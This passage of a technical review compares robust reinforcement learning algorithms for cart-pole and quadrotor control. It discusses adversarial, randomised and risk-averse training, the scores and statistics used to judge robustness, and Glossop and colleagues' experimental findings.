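RARL does not have to finish each phase before switching, and Tanabe and colleagues accept that stopping early would reduce this problem. But they also object that each player's environment changes whenever the other learns, and that the controller's critic does not take the adversary's choice as an input.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes a trade-off between robustness and ease of training. A fully rational adversary leads to the most robust solution, but that solution is hard to find. A random adversary leaves an ordinary, easier training problem but produces a less robust controller. The curriculum concerns adversaries of limited rationality, which lie between these extremes.

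### RAP and action-robust training: adversaries that alter the command

Even if training stabilizes, a controller trained against a single adversary may learn the wrong behaviour. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean into it, and may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south. Making the adversary's force random does not solve this, because the robot still leans north if the randomness is small, and the gusts cancel out on average if it is large. Either way, the robot does not learn that a strong, steady wind could come from the north or the south.

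RAP (robustness via adversary populations) trains $n$ adversaries. At the start of each episode the program picks adversary $i$ at random, and that adversary acts until the episode ends. The robot executes

$$\tilde a_t=a_t+\alpha\,\bar a^{\,i}_t$$

where $\bar a^{\,i}_t$ is the adversary's action and $\alpha$ sets its strength. After a batch of episodes, PPO updates the controller on all of them and each adversary only on the episodes in which it acted. Nothing in the objective rewards the adversaries for being different. They start from different random parameters, and if the controller learns to defeat one of them, another can gain by pushing in a direction that the controller neglects. If there is only one way to make the robot fail, Vinitsky and colleagues expect all the adversaries to end up the same.

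The controller is trained to maximize its average return over the population of adversaries. Each adversary is trained to find a worst case, but if one of ten finds a very damaging attack, the controller faces that attack in only about a tenth of its training. If the number of episodes is fixed, a larger population also gives each adversary fewer episodes to learn from, about a tenth of the total when there are ten adversaries.

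RAP differs from RARL in what its adversaries disturb as well as in how many there are, because they alter the controller's actions. Glossop and colleagues kept this difference, training RAP with disturbed actions and RARL with a force on the pole's centre of mass, so their comparison does not isolate the benefit of using a population of adversaries. RAP's controller also never encounters the equivalent of a tap on the pole or a wrong pole length in training, because no action disturbance can imitate either.

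Tessler and colleagues also disturb the command, but their adversary takes a share of it instead of adding to it. In the first of their two versions, the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the robot executes

$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

This formula is the same as the RRLS wrapper's, except that $\alpha$ is the adversary's share instead of the controller's, so $\alpha=0.1$ here corresponds to $\alpha=0.9$ in the wrapper. In the second version, the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary's command completely replaces the controller's with probability $\alpha$ at each step.

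Suppose that commands range from −10 N to 10 N, the controller outputs 10 N, the adversary outputs −10 N, and $\alpha=0.1$. NR-MDP applies 8 N to the cart at every step. PR-MDP applies 10 N at most steps and −10 N at about one in ten, which also averages 8 N. RAP's formula gives 9 N, because it doesn't scale down the controller's command. Tessler and colleagues compare PR-MDP to sudden pushes and NR-MDP to a constant opposing force, such as the one a heavier robot would produce.

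Their deep-learning implementation extends DDPG. A single critic scores the command that the robot executes, and training uses the critic's gradient to adjust the controller to raise that score and the adversary to lower it. They chose ten controller updates per adversary update for PR-MDP and one for NR-MDP. They prove that an idealised version of the PR method converges, but call the neural-network versions heuristics. DDPG searches only deterministic policies, which is a further problem for NR-MDP because its best policy may have to randomise.

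Action-robust training is appealing because the designer has to choose only one number, $\alpha$, and does not need a list of uncertain masses or lengths. However, it prepares the controller only for changes whose effects an altered command can reproduce.

### Domain randomisation and M2TD3: changing the physics

Domain randomisation draws new physical parameters before each training episode. A standard algorithm then trains the policy as usual, but the policy doesn't receive these parameters as input. Glossop and colleagues added domain randomisation to PPO. When they compared it with the other methods, they drew pole lengths from 0.1 to 1.0, around a default of 0.5, and also varied the masses of the cart and pole.

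Domain randomisation maximises the average return, so a policy that fails badly at one pole length can still score well. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a variant, EPOpt, that reduces this problem by optimising CVaR, the average return over only the worst-performing parameter draws.

M2TD3 (max-min TD3) optimizes the policy for the worst-case values of the uncertain parameters $\omega$, such as pole length and pole mass. Tanabe and colleagues extend TD3's critic to $Q(s,a,\omega)$, the estimated return after action $a$ in state $s$ if the parameters are $\omega$. The policy receives only $s$, so the finished controller does not need the pole's length as an input.

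The extra input makes it cheap to search for bad parameters. A program can calculate from the critic how the estimated return would change if the pole were slightly longer, without simulating a longer pole. During training, the program draws an $\omega$ for each episode, keeps it constant until the episode ends, and stores it with every transition. The critic learns from these transitions at every step. At regular intervals the program also updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ and its current candidate for the worst physics, $\hat\omega$:

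$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\lambda_\theta\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\hat\omega),\qquad \hat\omega\leftarrow\hat\omega-\lambda_\omega\nabla_{\hat\omega}J(\theta,\hat\omega)$$

$J$ is the average of $Q(s,\pi_\theta(s),\hat\omega)$ over stored states, and the two $\lambda$s are step sizes. Each update adjusts the policy to raise the estimated return and the candidate to lower it. Simultaneous small steps like these reached the equilibrium in the toy example.

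A single candidate can get stuck. For example, a policy might fail with both very short and very long poles. If the candidate settles at the short end, the policy improves on short poles but may get worse on long ones, and the candidate cannot cross the easy lengths in between by taking small steps. Tanabe and colleagues therefore keep five candidates and train the policy against whichever is currently worst. The program replaces a candidate with a random one if it drifts too close to another or is rarely the worst. The extra candidates seem to matter, since using only one cut the worst-case return from 822 to 577 in their tests on a pendulum with an uncertain pole mass.

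The critic is only useful where it has been trained on data, so M2TD3 first draws $\omega$ evenly from the whole uncertainty set, then increasingly from near the candidates. Unlike M2TD3, the related method M3DDPG lets its opponent choose new parameters at every step, which Tanabe and colleagues consider too cautious for constant errors such as a wrong pole length.

### ATLA and smooth policies: false sensor readings

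Zhang and colleagues (2020) define a state-adversarial MDP to model an adversary that alters sensor readings, which none of the adversaries so far does. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of the readings that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$. Typically, $B(s)$ allows each reading to be wrong by up to some fixed amount.

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains a controller in this setting. The adversary sees the true state and proposes an error for each reading. The program trims any error that exceeds the limit and passes the false readings to the controller. Training alternates as in RARL, with one PPO update for the controller and one for the adversary.

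Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with an LSTM, a type of network that retains information from past inputs, because memory can help against false readings. They trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps. They found that training the controller's critic on the false readings gave better results than training it on the true state, which is available in simulation.

The 2020 paper takes a different route, without a learned adversary. If a policy responds to nearby readings with nearly the same action, a small sensor error cannot change its behaviour much. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound. The most that the worst adversary can take from the policy's expected return, from any starting state, is at most

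$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $D$ is the greatest distance between the policy's action distributions for a true state and a permitted false reading of it. $D$ runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

The bound justifies penalising $D$ in training, but it guarantees very little in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$, the constant in front of $D$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, the expected return cannot exceed 100 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below about 0.005. For a policy with normally distributed commands, this requires that sensor errors shift the average command by no more than about 1.3% of its standard deviation.

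Since $D$ is hard to compute, the PPO version penalises a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the spread of the commands does not depend on the state, this reduces for a single command to

$$\frac{(m_{\hat s}-m_s)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $m_s$ and $m_{\hat s}$ are the average commands for the true and false readings and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A sensor error that moves the average force by 1 N, with $\sigma=2$ N, costs 0.125. The penalty needs no attacked episodes, but each update has to search for the nearby false reading that changes the command most. It can also be combined with ATLA, because the adversary looks for poor strategy in the controller while the penalty deals with the network's oversensitivity to its inputs.

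### WCPG and RAAC: training on the worst returns

WCPG (worst-case policy gradient) and RAAC (risk-averse actor-critic) maximize CVaR, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns, instead of the mean return, so their critics must learn the distribution of returns. Neither algorithm uses an adversary or changes the simulator.

WCPG assumes a normal distribution. It learns both the mean return $Q(s,a)$ and the variance $\Upsilon(s,a)$, and scores each action, in the form that Glossop and colleagues give, by

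$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha)=Q(s,a)-\frac{\phi(\alpha)}{\Phi(\alpha)}\sqrt{\Upsilon(s,a)}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. Read literally, this formula does not give CVaR. It is correct if the number inside $\phi$ and $\Phi$ is the cut-off in standard deviations, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, instead of the fraction $\alpha$. For the worst 10% of returns, the cut-off is −1.28 and the multiplier is 1.755.

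Suppose that one push on the cart has a mean return of 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and another has a mean of 190 with a standard deviation of 5. Their CVaR scores are

$$200-1.755\times20=164.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad190-1.755\times5=181.2$$

An ordinary algorithm prefers the first push and WCPG prefers the second.

Putting $\alpha=0.1$ directly into the printed formula gives a multiplier of only 0.735, which corresponds to the worst 54% of returns. Putting in $\alpha=1$ gives 0.288, but the multiplier should be zero because CVaR at $\alpha=1$ equals the mean. If the code follows the printed formula, WCPG's settings for $\alpha$ are much closer in effect than their labels suggest.

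RAAC drops the assumption of a normal distribution. Its critic $Z(s,a;\tau)$ takes a percentile $\tau$ as an input, so that $Z(s,a;0.05)$ is the return that 5% of runs fall below. CVaR is then an average over the lowest percentiles:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha Z(s,a;\tau)\,d\tau\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K Z(s,a;\tau_k)$$

with each $\tau_k$ drawn evenly between 0 and $\alpha$. (Glossop and colleagues print an extra $1/\alpha$ in the last expression, which rescales the scores of all actions equally.) This can describe a controller that usually balances the pole for the whole episode and occasionally drops it at once, which a normal distribution describes badly. The group built both methods on SAC. Their WCPG draws a new $\alpha$ for every training episode, while their RAAC keeps it fixed.

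Neither method requires knowledge of future disturbances, but both can learn caution only from the randomness present in training. If the nominal simulator is deterministic, the only randomness after a given state and action comes from the policy's own later actions. CVaR training then favours situations in which small random changes in force do little harm. This resembles training with mild action noise, and it doesn't expose the policy to a changed pole length or incorrect observations.

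*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding risk sensitivity to RARL. It also regularises the critics. It cites earlier criticism that RARL does not model risk explicitly and so cannot avoid catastrophic events.

### What each method requires

Zouitine and colleagues divide robust methods into those that learn only from the nominal environment and those that can also sample altered environments. They consider the nominal-only methods mathematically sounder. They also consider them weaker in performance, because they cannot learn from transitions that never occur under the nominal physics. In the table, "beyond nominal" means that training includes such transitions.

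| Method | Site it trains against | What the designer must specify | Beyond nominal? | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, SAC, TD3 | None | Nothing about disturbances | No | None |
| RARL | Dynamics (external forces) | Where the adversary pushes, and its maximum force | Yes | One adversary, with its own episodes |
| RAP | Action | Adversary strength and number of adversaries | Yes, through altered commands | Several adversaries, which share the controller's episodes |
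| PR-MDP, NR-MDP | Action | The adversary's probability or share $\alpha$ | Yes, through altered commands | One adversary |
| Domain randomisation | Dynamics (parameters) | Which parameters vary, and their distribution | Yes | No extra network, but a more varied task to learn |
| M2TD3 | Dynamics (parameters) | Which parameters vary, and their ranges | Yes | A critic with more inputs, and a search over several candidates |
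| ATLA | Observation | Largest error in each reading | No; only the readings change | One adversary, with its own episodes; memory in the LSTM version |
| Smoothness penalty | Observation | Largest error in each reading | No | A search for the worst nearby reading at each update |
| WCPG | None | The fraction $\alpha$, or a range for it | No | A second value function, for the variance |
| RAAC | None | The fraction $\alpha$ | No | A critic for the whole distribution, sampled several times per update |

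## How is robustness scored, and how can a score mislead?

PPO maximises the average return, M2TD3 the worst-case return, and WCPG the CVaR of the return. To compare them, a tester has to pick one score for all three, and that choice can determine which looks most robust.

### The length-normalised return

In their main experiments, Glossop and colleagues start from a cost for each control step:

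$$J_i=(x_i-x^{\text{goal}})^\top W_x\,(x_i-x^{\text{goal}})+(u_i-u^{\text{goal}})^\top W_u\,(u_i-u^{\text{goal}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the full true state at step $i$, $u_i$ is the input, and "goal" marks the target for each. The constant matrices $W_x$ and $W_u$ set how much each kind of error counts. If they are diagonal, the cost is a weighted sum of squared errors.

The reward for the step is $e^{-J_i}$, which is 1 when everything is on target and approaches 0 as the errors grow. A cost of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.90, a cost of 1 gives 0.37, and a cost of 5 gives 0.007. The score adds up the rewards in each episode, divides by the number of steps that the episode lasted, and averages over 25 episodes:

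$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{L_j}e^{-J_{ij}}$$

The length $L_j$ is at most 250 steps, and less if the controller fails early.

Using the true state makes sense because a false sensor reading then lowers the score only through the actions it causes. The input term is more awkward because, if $u_i$ is the policy's command and its target is zero, a controller that perfectly cancels a constant push still incurs a penalty at every step.

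The division by $L_j$ is a more serious problem. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step and drops the pole after 10 steps, while another earns 0.8 per step for all 250. Their scores are

$$\frac{10\times0.9}{10}=0.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{250\times0.8}{250}=0.8$$

so the agent that dropped the pole wins. Dividing both totals by 250 gives 0.036 and 0.8.

Averaging over 25 episodes does not fix this. If the second agent started dropping the pole in five of its 25 episodes, each time after 10 steps at 0.9 per step, its score would rise from 0.80 to 0.82. If each episode's total were always divided by 250, the score would fall to 0.65.

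The flaw weakens the comparison made after training, but it probably did little harm during training itself, because PPO and SAC learn from a sum of per-step rewards. Those rewards are always positive, so an early fall reduces the agent's return.

In her earlier account for the Vector Institute, Glossop reports that SAC scored slightly higher than other controllers under large step disturbances on the action, and she attributes this to SAC failing quickly. In her example with a 4.5 N step, SAC fails while PPO stabilises the cart-pole. She gives the same explanation for SAC's high score in a sawtooth test on the dynamics.

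A short episode has a higher average because it consists mostly of early steps, when the pole is still near upright. She attributes the higher average to the smaller denominator, but the numerator shrinks too.

She calls her score a negative quadratic return, which would be $-J_i$ without the exponential. The flaw is the same there, since ten steps at −0.1 beat 250 steps at −0.2. (Her plots may already have used the exponential, because she describes the reward of failing controllers as dropping to zero, and zero is the best possible value of $-J_i$.)

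The score is still useful, since it drops steeply in many tests once controllers start losing control of the pole. But a high score under a strong disturbance could mean either good control or a fast failure, and the reader needs a second number, such as average episode length, to tell which.

### Other scores for the same runs

For their supplementary tests, Glossop and colleagues switched to root-mean-square error (RMSE), a common measure in robotics:

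$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert x_i-x^{\text{goal}}\rVert^2}$$

RMSE leaves out the input, and because it has no exponential, a few large errors can dominate it. If it covers the whole cart-pole state, it also adds metres to radians. It has the same early-failure flaw if the average stops when the pole falls.

A lower RMSE under a different disturbance does not necessarily mean better control. PPO's RMSE was 17.3 when the physical parameters were multiplied by 1.5, but 6.9 when they were multiplied by 8. A pole eight times as long falls more slowly, so the errors may have had less time to grow.

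The other common scores are the failure rate (the share of episodes that end early), the average case, the worst case over a mesh and CVaR. The worst case over a mesh is the lowest mean return at any mesh point, whereas CVaR uses individual returns.

The scores can lead to very different conclusions. For example, two invented controllers might each get four runs on a short, a medium and a long pole, with a maximum return of 250.

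| Pole | Returns of the precise controller | Returns of the steady controller |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 240, 240, 240, 40 | 230, 230, 230, 230 |
| Medium | 240, 240, 240, 40 | 230, 230, 230, 230 |
| Long | 240, 240, 240, 40 | 120, 120, 120, 120 |

The precise controller drops the pole once at each pole length, after 50 steps with a reward of 0.8 per step. The steady controller never drops it, but holds the long pole well off target. We can calculate an RMSE from these returns if we assume that the error is constant within each episode, all the state weights are 1, and the reward does not penalize the input.

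| Score | Precise | Steady | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised return | 0.92 | 0.77 | Precise |
| RMSE, averaged over episodes | 0.27 | 0.48 | Precise |
| Worst case over the three lengths | 190 | 120 | Precise |
| Average return | 190 | 193 | Steady |
| CVaR at 25% | 40 | 120 | Steady |
| Failure rate | 25% | 0% | Steady |

Surprisingly, the controller that drops the pole does better in the worst-case row, because its falls are spread evenly over the three lengths and the average at each length hides them. Which controller is better depends on how serious a fall is. If a fall destroys the robot, CVaR and the failure rate are the relevant scores.

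The worst case over a mesh is also biased downward. Suppose a controller's true mean return is 200 at every mesh point, and random variation between runs gives each estimate a standard error of 10. The lowest of ten such estimates will be about 185 on average, and the lowest of a thousand about 168. So worst-case scores from meshes of different sizes aren't comparable, and the bias lowers the score of a controller with erratic returns more than that of a consistent one.

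A tester can also search for the worst case instead of listing candidate disturbances. *UACER* (2025), which proposes a new adversarial training method, freezes the finished controller, trains a new adversary against it, and then tests the controller against that adversary. This can find failures that lie between mesh points, but a poorly trained adversary makes the controller look robust even if it isn't.

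A fair comparison of controllers also requires adversaries with equal powers. Zouitine and colleagues tested RARL and NR-MDP, each against the adversary it had trained with. On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP scored about 11,000 and RARL about −74, but they warn that this doesn't show NR-MDP is better, because the two adversaries drew on different uncertainty sets.

### The relative score in RRLS

Raw returns on different robots have different scales, so they cannot go straight into one average. Zouitine and colleagues therefore rescale each algorithm's return $v$ on each task:

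$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}\rvert}$$

A score of 0 means the algorithm did as well as TD3 trained on the nominal physics. A score of 1 means it beat TD3 by as much as M2TD3 did, provided M2TD3 beat TD3, which it did on average in every reported task. A negative score means the algorithm did worse than TD3. On Ant, the worst-case returns were −124 for TD3, 2,323 for M2TD3 and 960 for RARL, so RARL scores $1084/2446=0.44$.

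This rescaling can mislead when TD3 and M2TD3 perform similarly, because dividing by the small gap between them magnifies both real differences and noise. On the humanoid stand-up task, the worst-case returns were 64,577 for TD3 and 71,901 for M2TD3, a gap of 7,324. The standard deviations over ten training seeds were 16,607 and 24,317. After rescaling, these become ±2.27 and ±3.32, on a scale where the gap between TD3 and M2TD3 is 1.

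The gap itself is uncertain. With ten seeds each, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16607^2+24317^2}{10}}\approx 9300$$

which is larger than the gap, so the data don't even settle which of the two algorithms is better on this task. If a rerun happened to halve the gap and left the other returns alone, every other algorithm's humanoid score would double.

An unreliable scale on one task can also distort the average across tasks. NR-MDP's worst-case scores on the five tasks were −0.25, −0.10, −0.31, −2.22 and −0.04, with a mean of −0.58. The −2.22 is from the humanoid task, which has the least reliable scale and accounts for about three-quarters of NR-MDP's apparent deficit. Without it, the mean would be −0.18.

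The ranking of methods can also depend on whether the score uses the worst case or the average case. RARL averages 0.33 across the tasks in the worst case, which is better than TD3, but −0.30 in the average case, which is worse.

### Choices that come before the score

If two algorithms' performance curves cross, the range of disturbances tested can determine which one scores better. In step tests on actions and observations, Glossop and colleagues found that SAC scored slightly higher than PPO at low magnitudes but failed at a smaller disturbance. SAC would have come out ahead in a test limited to low magnitudes. Plotting the whole curve, as they did, avoids this problem. Another option is to report the largest disturbance at which a controller still succeeds in, for example, 95% of episodes.

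Comparing disturbance sites is harder than comparing algorithms because disturbances at different sites can have different units. Two algorithms can be tested with the same push in newtons. But action disturbances are measured in newtons and observation disturbances in metres and radians, so their curves can't share a horizontal axis without a conversion between sensor error and force.

Testing from a single initial state, as Glossop and colleagues did, treats the algorithms equally but makes the results depend on that state. For example, a constant push to the right helps at first if the pole starts out leaning right, because it moves the cart back under the pole, but hurts if the pole starts out leaning left. Testing from many starting states, with pushes in both directions, would average out these effects.

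Some testers score robustness as the share of nominal performance that a controller keeps, which favours controllers that already perform poorly without disturbances. In one of the supplementary cart-pole tests, noise on both observations and actions raised the RMSE of a version of RAAC by only 5%, from 21.7 to 22.8. PPO's RMSE rose more than tenfold, from 0.20 to 2.14, but was still less than a tenth of RAAC's.

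A comparison should report nominal performance as well as disturbed performance, because disturbed performance alone doesn't show whether a more robust controller does worse under nominal conditions. At one adversary strength, RARL's RMSE under scaled-up parameters was 5.8, compared with 17.6 for PPO, but its nominal RMSE was 3.0, compared with 0.2 for PPO.

Tuning effort is easy to overlook because the final scores don't show it. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of tuning effort, compared ten algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% without outlier settings. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but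 the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much as they did between seeds, so thorough tuning does reduce this source of variation.

None of those algorithms is among the robust methods discussed here, and learning from fixed data may be unusually sensitive to settings. But Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with algorithms related to PPO in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. On a block-pushing task, lowering PPO's clipping limit $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them ahead of a fourth.

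An equal tuning budget may still be unfair to robust algorithms. RARL and RAP need settings for the adversary as well as the controller, so the same number of trials covers less of their search space. The choice of tuning score also affects the comparison. Tuning on nominal return selects against settings that give up some nominal return for robustness, while tuning on the test disturbances overstates how well any algorithm would handle a new fault.

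The choice of tasks can also change the winner. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets, and subsets of 10 to 15 had a different winner from the full collection 20–25% of the time. The main results of Glossop and colleagues come from one task, the cart-pole.

### Seeds and intervals

Training involves chance, from the initial network weights to the actions the policy tries, so the same algorithm produces a different policy each time it runs. Measuring how much the algorithm's results vary therefore requires training it several times, because repeated test episodes with one policy show only how much that policy's return varies.

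Suppose trained policies differ in their true mean return with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and the episodes of any one policy vary with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The average over $S$ trained policies with $E$ episodes each then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{S\,E}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 30 between policies and 30 between episodes of the same policy, testing one policy for 25 episodes gives a mean score with a standard error of 30.6. Calculating the error only from the spread between those episodes would give 6. Testing ten policies for five episodes each, as in RRLS, reduces the standard error to 10.4. With a single policy, it can't fall below 30, however many episodes are run.

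Glossop and colleagues averaged their nominal training curves over ten runs, but they do not say how many trained policies the 25 test episodes came from. In their supplementary material, they report PPO's nominal cart-pole RMSE as 0.179, 0.215 and 0.202 in three separate comparisons, so a difference of 0.03 between two algorithms on that test is weak evidence that one is better. With noise on observations and actions, PPO's RMSE was 2.531 ± 5.961. RMSE cannot be negative, so a spread that much larger than the mean suggests that a few runs went very badly while most went well.

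The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval from few runs. A program resamples the existing results with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default, but Student's t interval where its assumptions hold, because the bootstrap needs more data to give a tight interval.

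*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computer software, warns that resampling only the individual test runs greatly understates the uncertainty. It proposes resampling at every level of the experiment. For a robustness test, this would mean drawing trained policies first, then initial states, then episodes.

Much of the current guidance goes back to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, where published comparisons had mostly used three or five runs, and measured how much the results changed with smaller samples. They recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately for each task and combines the tasks in one interval. It worked well from about ten runs per task, but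 with three runs the intervals were too narrow. The cart-pole is a single task with few runs, and they consider the bootstrap less useful in such cases because a few results represent the whole distribution poorly.

They also re-examined published results on six continuous-control tasks. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging so that outliers don't dominate. This suits robustness tests badly, because the bottom quarter often contains the failures the test is meant to find. In the invented example above, the precise controller has an interquartile mean of 240, exactly what it would have if it never dropped the pole. The performance profile from Agarwal and colleagues, which plots the share of runs that exceed each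 score, keeps the bad runs visible.

Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their algorithms with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank only slowly after that. They settled on ten seeds. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed altogether. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

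The number that a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to using reinforcement learning in the post-training of AI models, applies a standard calculation. At 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it comes to roughly

$$n\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds per algorithm, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected. With $\sigma=0.05$, a difference of 0.05 takes 16 seeds and a difference of 0.02 takes 99. Applied to the humanoid task in RRLS, the formula gives about 127 seeds to confirm M2TD3's lead over TD3, if the lead is real and as large as it looked. Zouitine and colleagues used ten, which is more than most.

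Robustness studies also make many comparisons at once. The main cart-pole experiments cover five disturbance shapes at three sites with four algorithms, which makes 90 pairwise comparisons before counting the different magnitudes. If all four algorithms were equally good, a test at the 5% level would flag four or five of those differences on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each difference would need a p-value below about 0.06%.

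A stricter test makes it harder to declare a winner, but failing to find one doesn't show that the algorithms are equal. Partly for this reason, Agarwal and colleagues advise against simply labelling results "significant" or "not significant". They say that when two intervals overlap, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference. Suppose a robust algorithm scores 0.05 more than PPO, with an interval for the difference from −0.10 to 0.20. That result is compatible with no benefit, but also with one large enough to matter on a real robot.

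## What did the cart-pole and quadrotor experiments find?

Glossop and colleagues presented their results in 2022 at a workshop on trustworthy AI for robots, part of the large machine learning conference NeurIPS. They planned a four-page version for a second workshop, about test conditions that differ from training conditions. The study describes the algorithms and software of 2022, and workshop papers usually get a lighter review than full conference papers. The main experiments use the cart-pole, and a supplement adds a quadrotor.

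### How the tests ran

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP on the nominal cart-pole, where the only disturbances came from the adversaries of RARL and RAP. They then tested the finished controllers from a single starting state, injecting one shape of disturbance at one site at a time. The task was to hold the cart at the centre of the track with the pole upright. They raised each disturbance until all the agents failed. (Impulses on the sensors were an exception, since even very large ones hardly affected any agent.)

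The training curves, which average ten runs, show how the agents performed without injected disturbances. SAC, PPO and RAP learned fastest. RARL was slower, which Glossop and colleagues expected because its controller also has to learn to counteract an adversary. But RAP's controller has to do that too, and it learned about as fast as PPO. In the supplement, they suggest that RARL's pushes on the pole are harder to deal with than RAP's altered commands.

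In her earlier account, Glossop describes a fifth controller that she trained, PPO with a safety layer, which corrects any action that would break a constraint. The layer could enforce only one constraint at a time, but the set-up had two, on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The controller did badly even without disturbances, so she left it out of the robustness tests.

### The cart-pole results by shape and site

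The table gives the results for the four remaining agents, as Glossop and colleagues describe them in the paper.

| Shape | On the dynamics | On the action | On the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Scores fall roughly in a straight line; no clear leader | Little harm; RAP slightly ahead | Little harm; PPO ahead at high levels |
| Step | Large losses at low magnitudes; RARL marginally ahead | PPO almost ideal up to about 5 N; SAC fails sooner | Steep drop once agents lose control; PPO best overall |
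| Impulse | Sudden failure; PPO withstands the most | Sudden failure; RAP fails before the other three | Almost no effect, even at very high values |
| Sawtooth | Low scores for all; RARL ahead at low amplitudes | PPO loses least, SAC does worst | Every agent's score soon drops to zero |
| Triangle | Much the same as sawtooth; SAC slightly worse | Much the same as sawtooth | Scores drop to zero even earlier |

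The results vary least in the dynamics column, where no agent coped well with forces on the pole, whatever their shape. These forces were not large. Glossop's examples of white noise have a standard deviation of 4 N on the action, but only 0.1, 0.5 and 1 N on the dynamics.

In the supplement, PPO's RMSE was 0.215 without disturbances. Action noise with a standard deviation of 3 N raised it only to 0.264, while random taps on the pole between −1 and 1 N raised it to 20.1. Disturbances at different sites usually have different units, but these are both forces in newtons, and the smaller force increased the error far more. The default pole has a mass of only 0.1 kg, so a 1 N tap is about equal to its weight.

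It is unclear where the taps land. The main text and Glossop's earlier account put them at the top of the pole, but the supplement puts them at the pole's centre of mass. A horizontal force at the top has twice the turning effect about the hinge as the same force at the centre of mass. If both descriptions are accurate, the main tests were harsher at the same force than both the supplementary tests and RARL's training, in which the adversary pushes at the centre of mass. If one description is wrong, the forces in the two sets of tests are directly comparable. In either case, the taps did much more harm than action noise.

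The results for observations are less uniform, because two of the five disturbance shapes, white noise and impulses, did almost no damage. White noise was about as harmless on the sensors as on the action. Impulses did far less damage on the sensors than on the action, which Glossop suggests is because the false readings last for only two time steps. This is the opposite of the study's overall claim that agents withstand action disturbances better than observation disturbances. That claim rests mainly on the sawtooth and triangle waves, where PPO kept most of its score with disturbed actions and every agent failed with disturbed sensors. Step disturbances eventually caused steep drops with both actions and observations, but the two cannot be compared directly because their units differ.

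Glossop and colleagues expected impulses to be easier than steps because an impulse is brief, and were surprised that scores fell just as dramatically. But a sudden fall means only that agents go from success to failure over a narrow range of magnitudes, and those magnitudes can still be large. The action impulse that Glossop illustrates is 110 N, more than twenty times the largest action step that PPO could withstand, so the original expectation was probably right. Glossop's earlier account also mentions that agents can handle larger magnitudes when the change is temporary.

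### Which agent did best

Glossop and colleagues describe a leading agent in ten of the fifteen combinations of disturbance shape and site, over at least part of the range. PPO leads in six, RARL in three and RAP in one. In the other five, the agents are too close to separate, or several share the lead.

RARL led in three tests, all with disturbances to the dynamics, and RAP led in only one, with a disturbance to the action. Each method's adversaries act on that same part of the system, so adversarial training may have helped a little against the kind of disturbance it used. The pattern doesn't always hold, though, since PPO beat RARL under impulses on the dynamics, and RAP was the weakest of the four controllers under impulses on the action.

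SAC scored particularly badly with sawtooth waves on the action, but when Glossop and colleagues rewatched the episodes, they saw RAP and RARL drop the pole more often. In her earlier account, Glossop attributes SAC's low score to how long it took to stabilise the cart-pole. A user who cares mainly about avoiding falls would therefore prefer SAC to the two robust algorithms in this test, despite its lower score.

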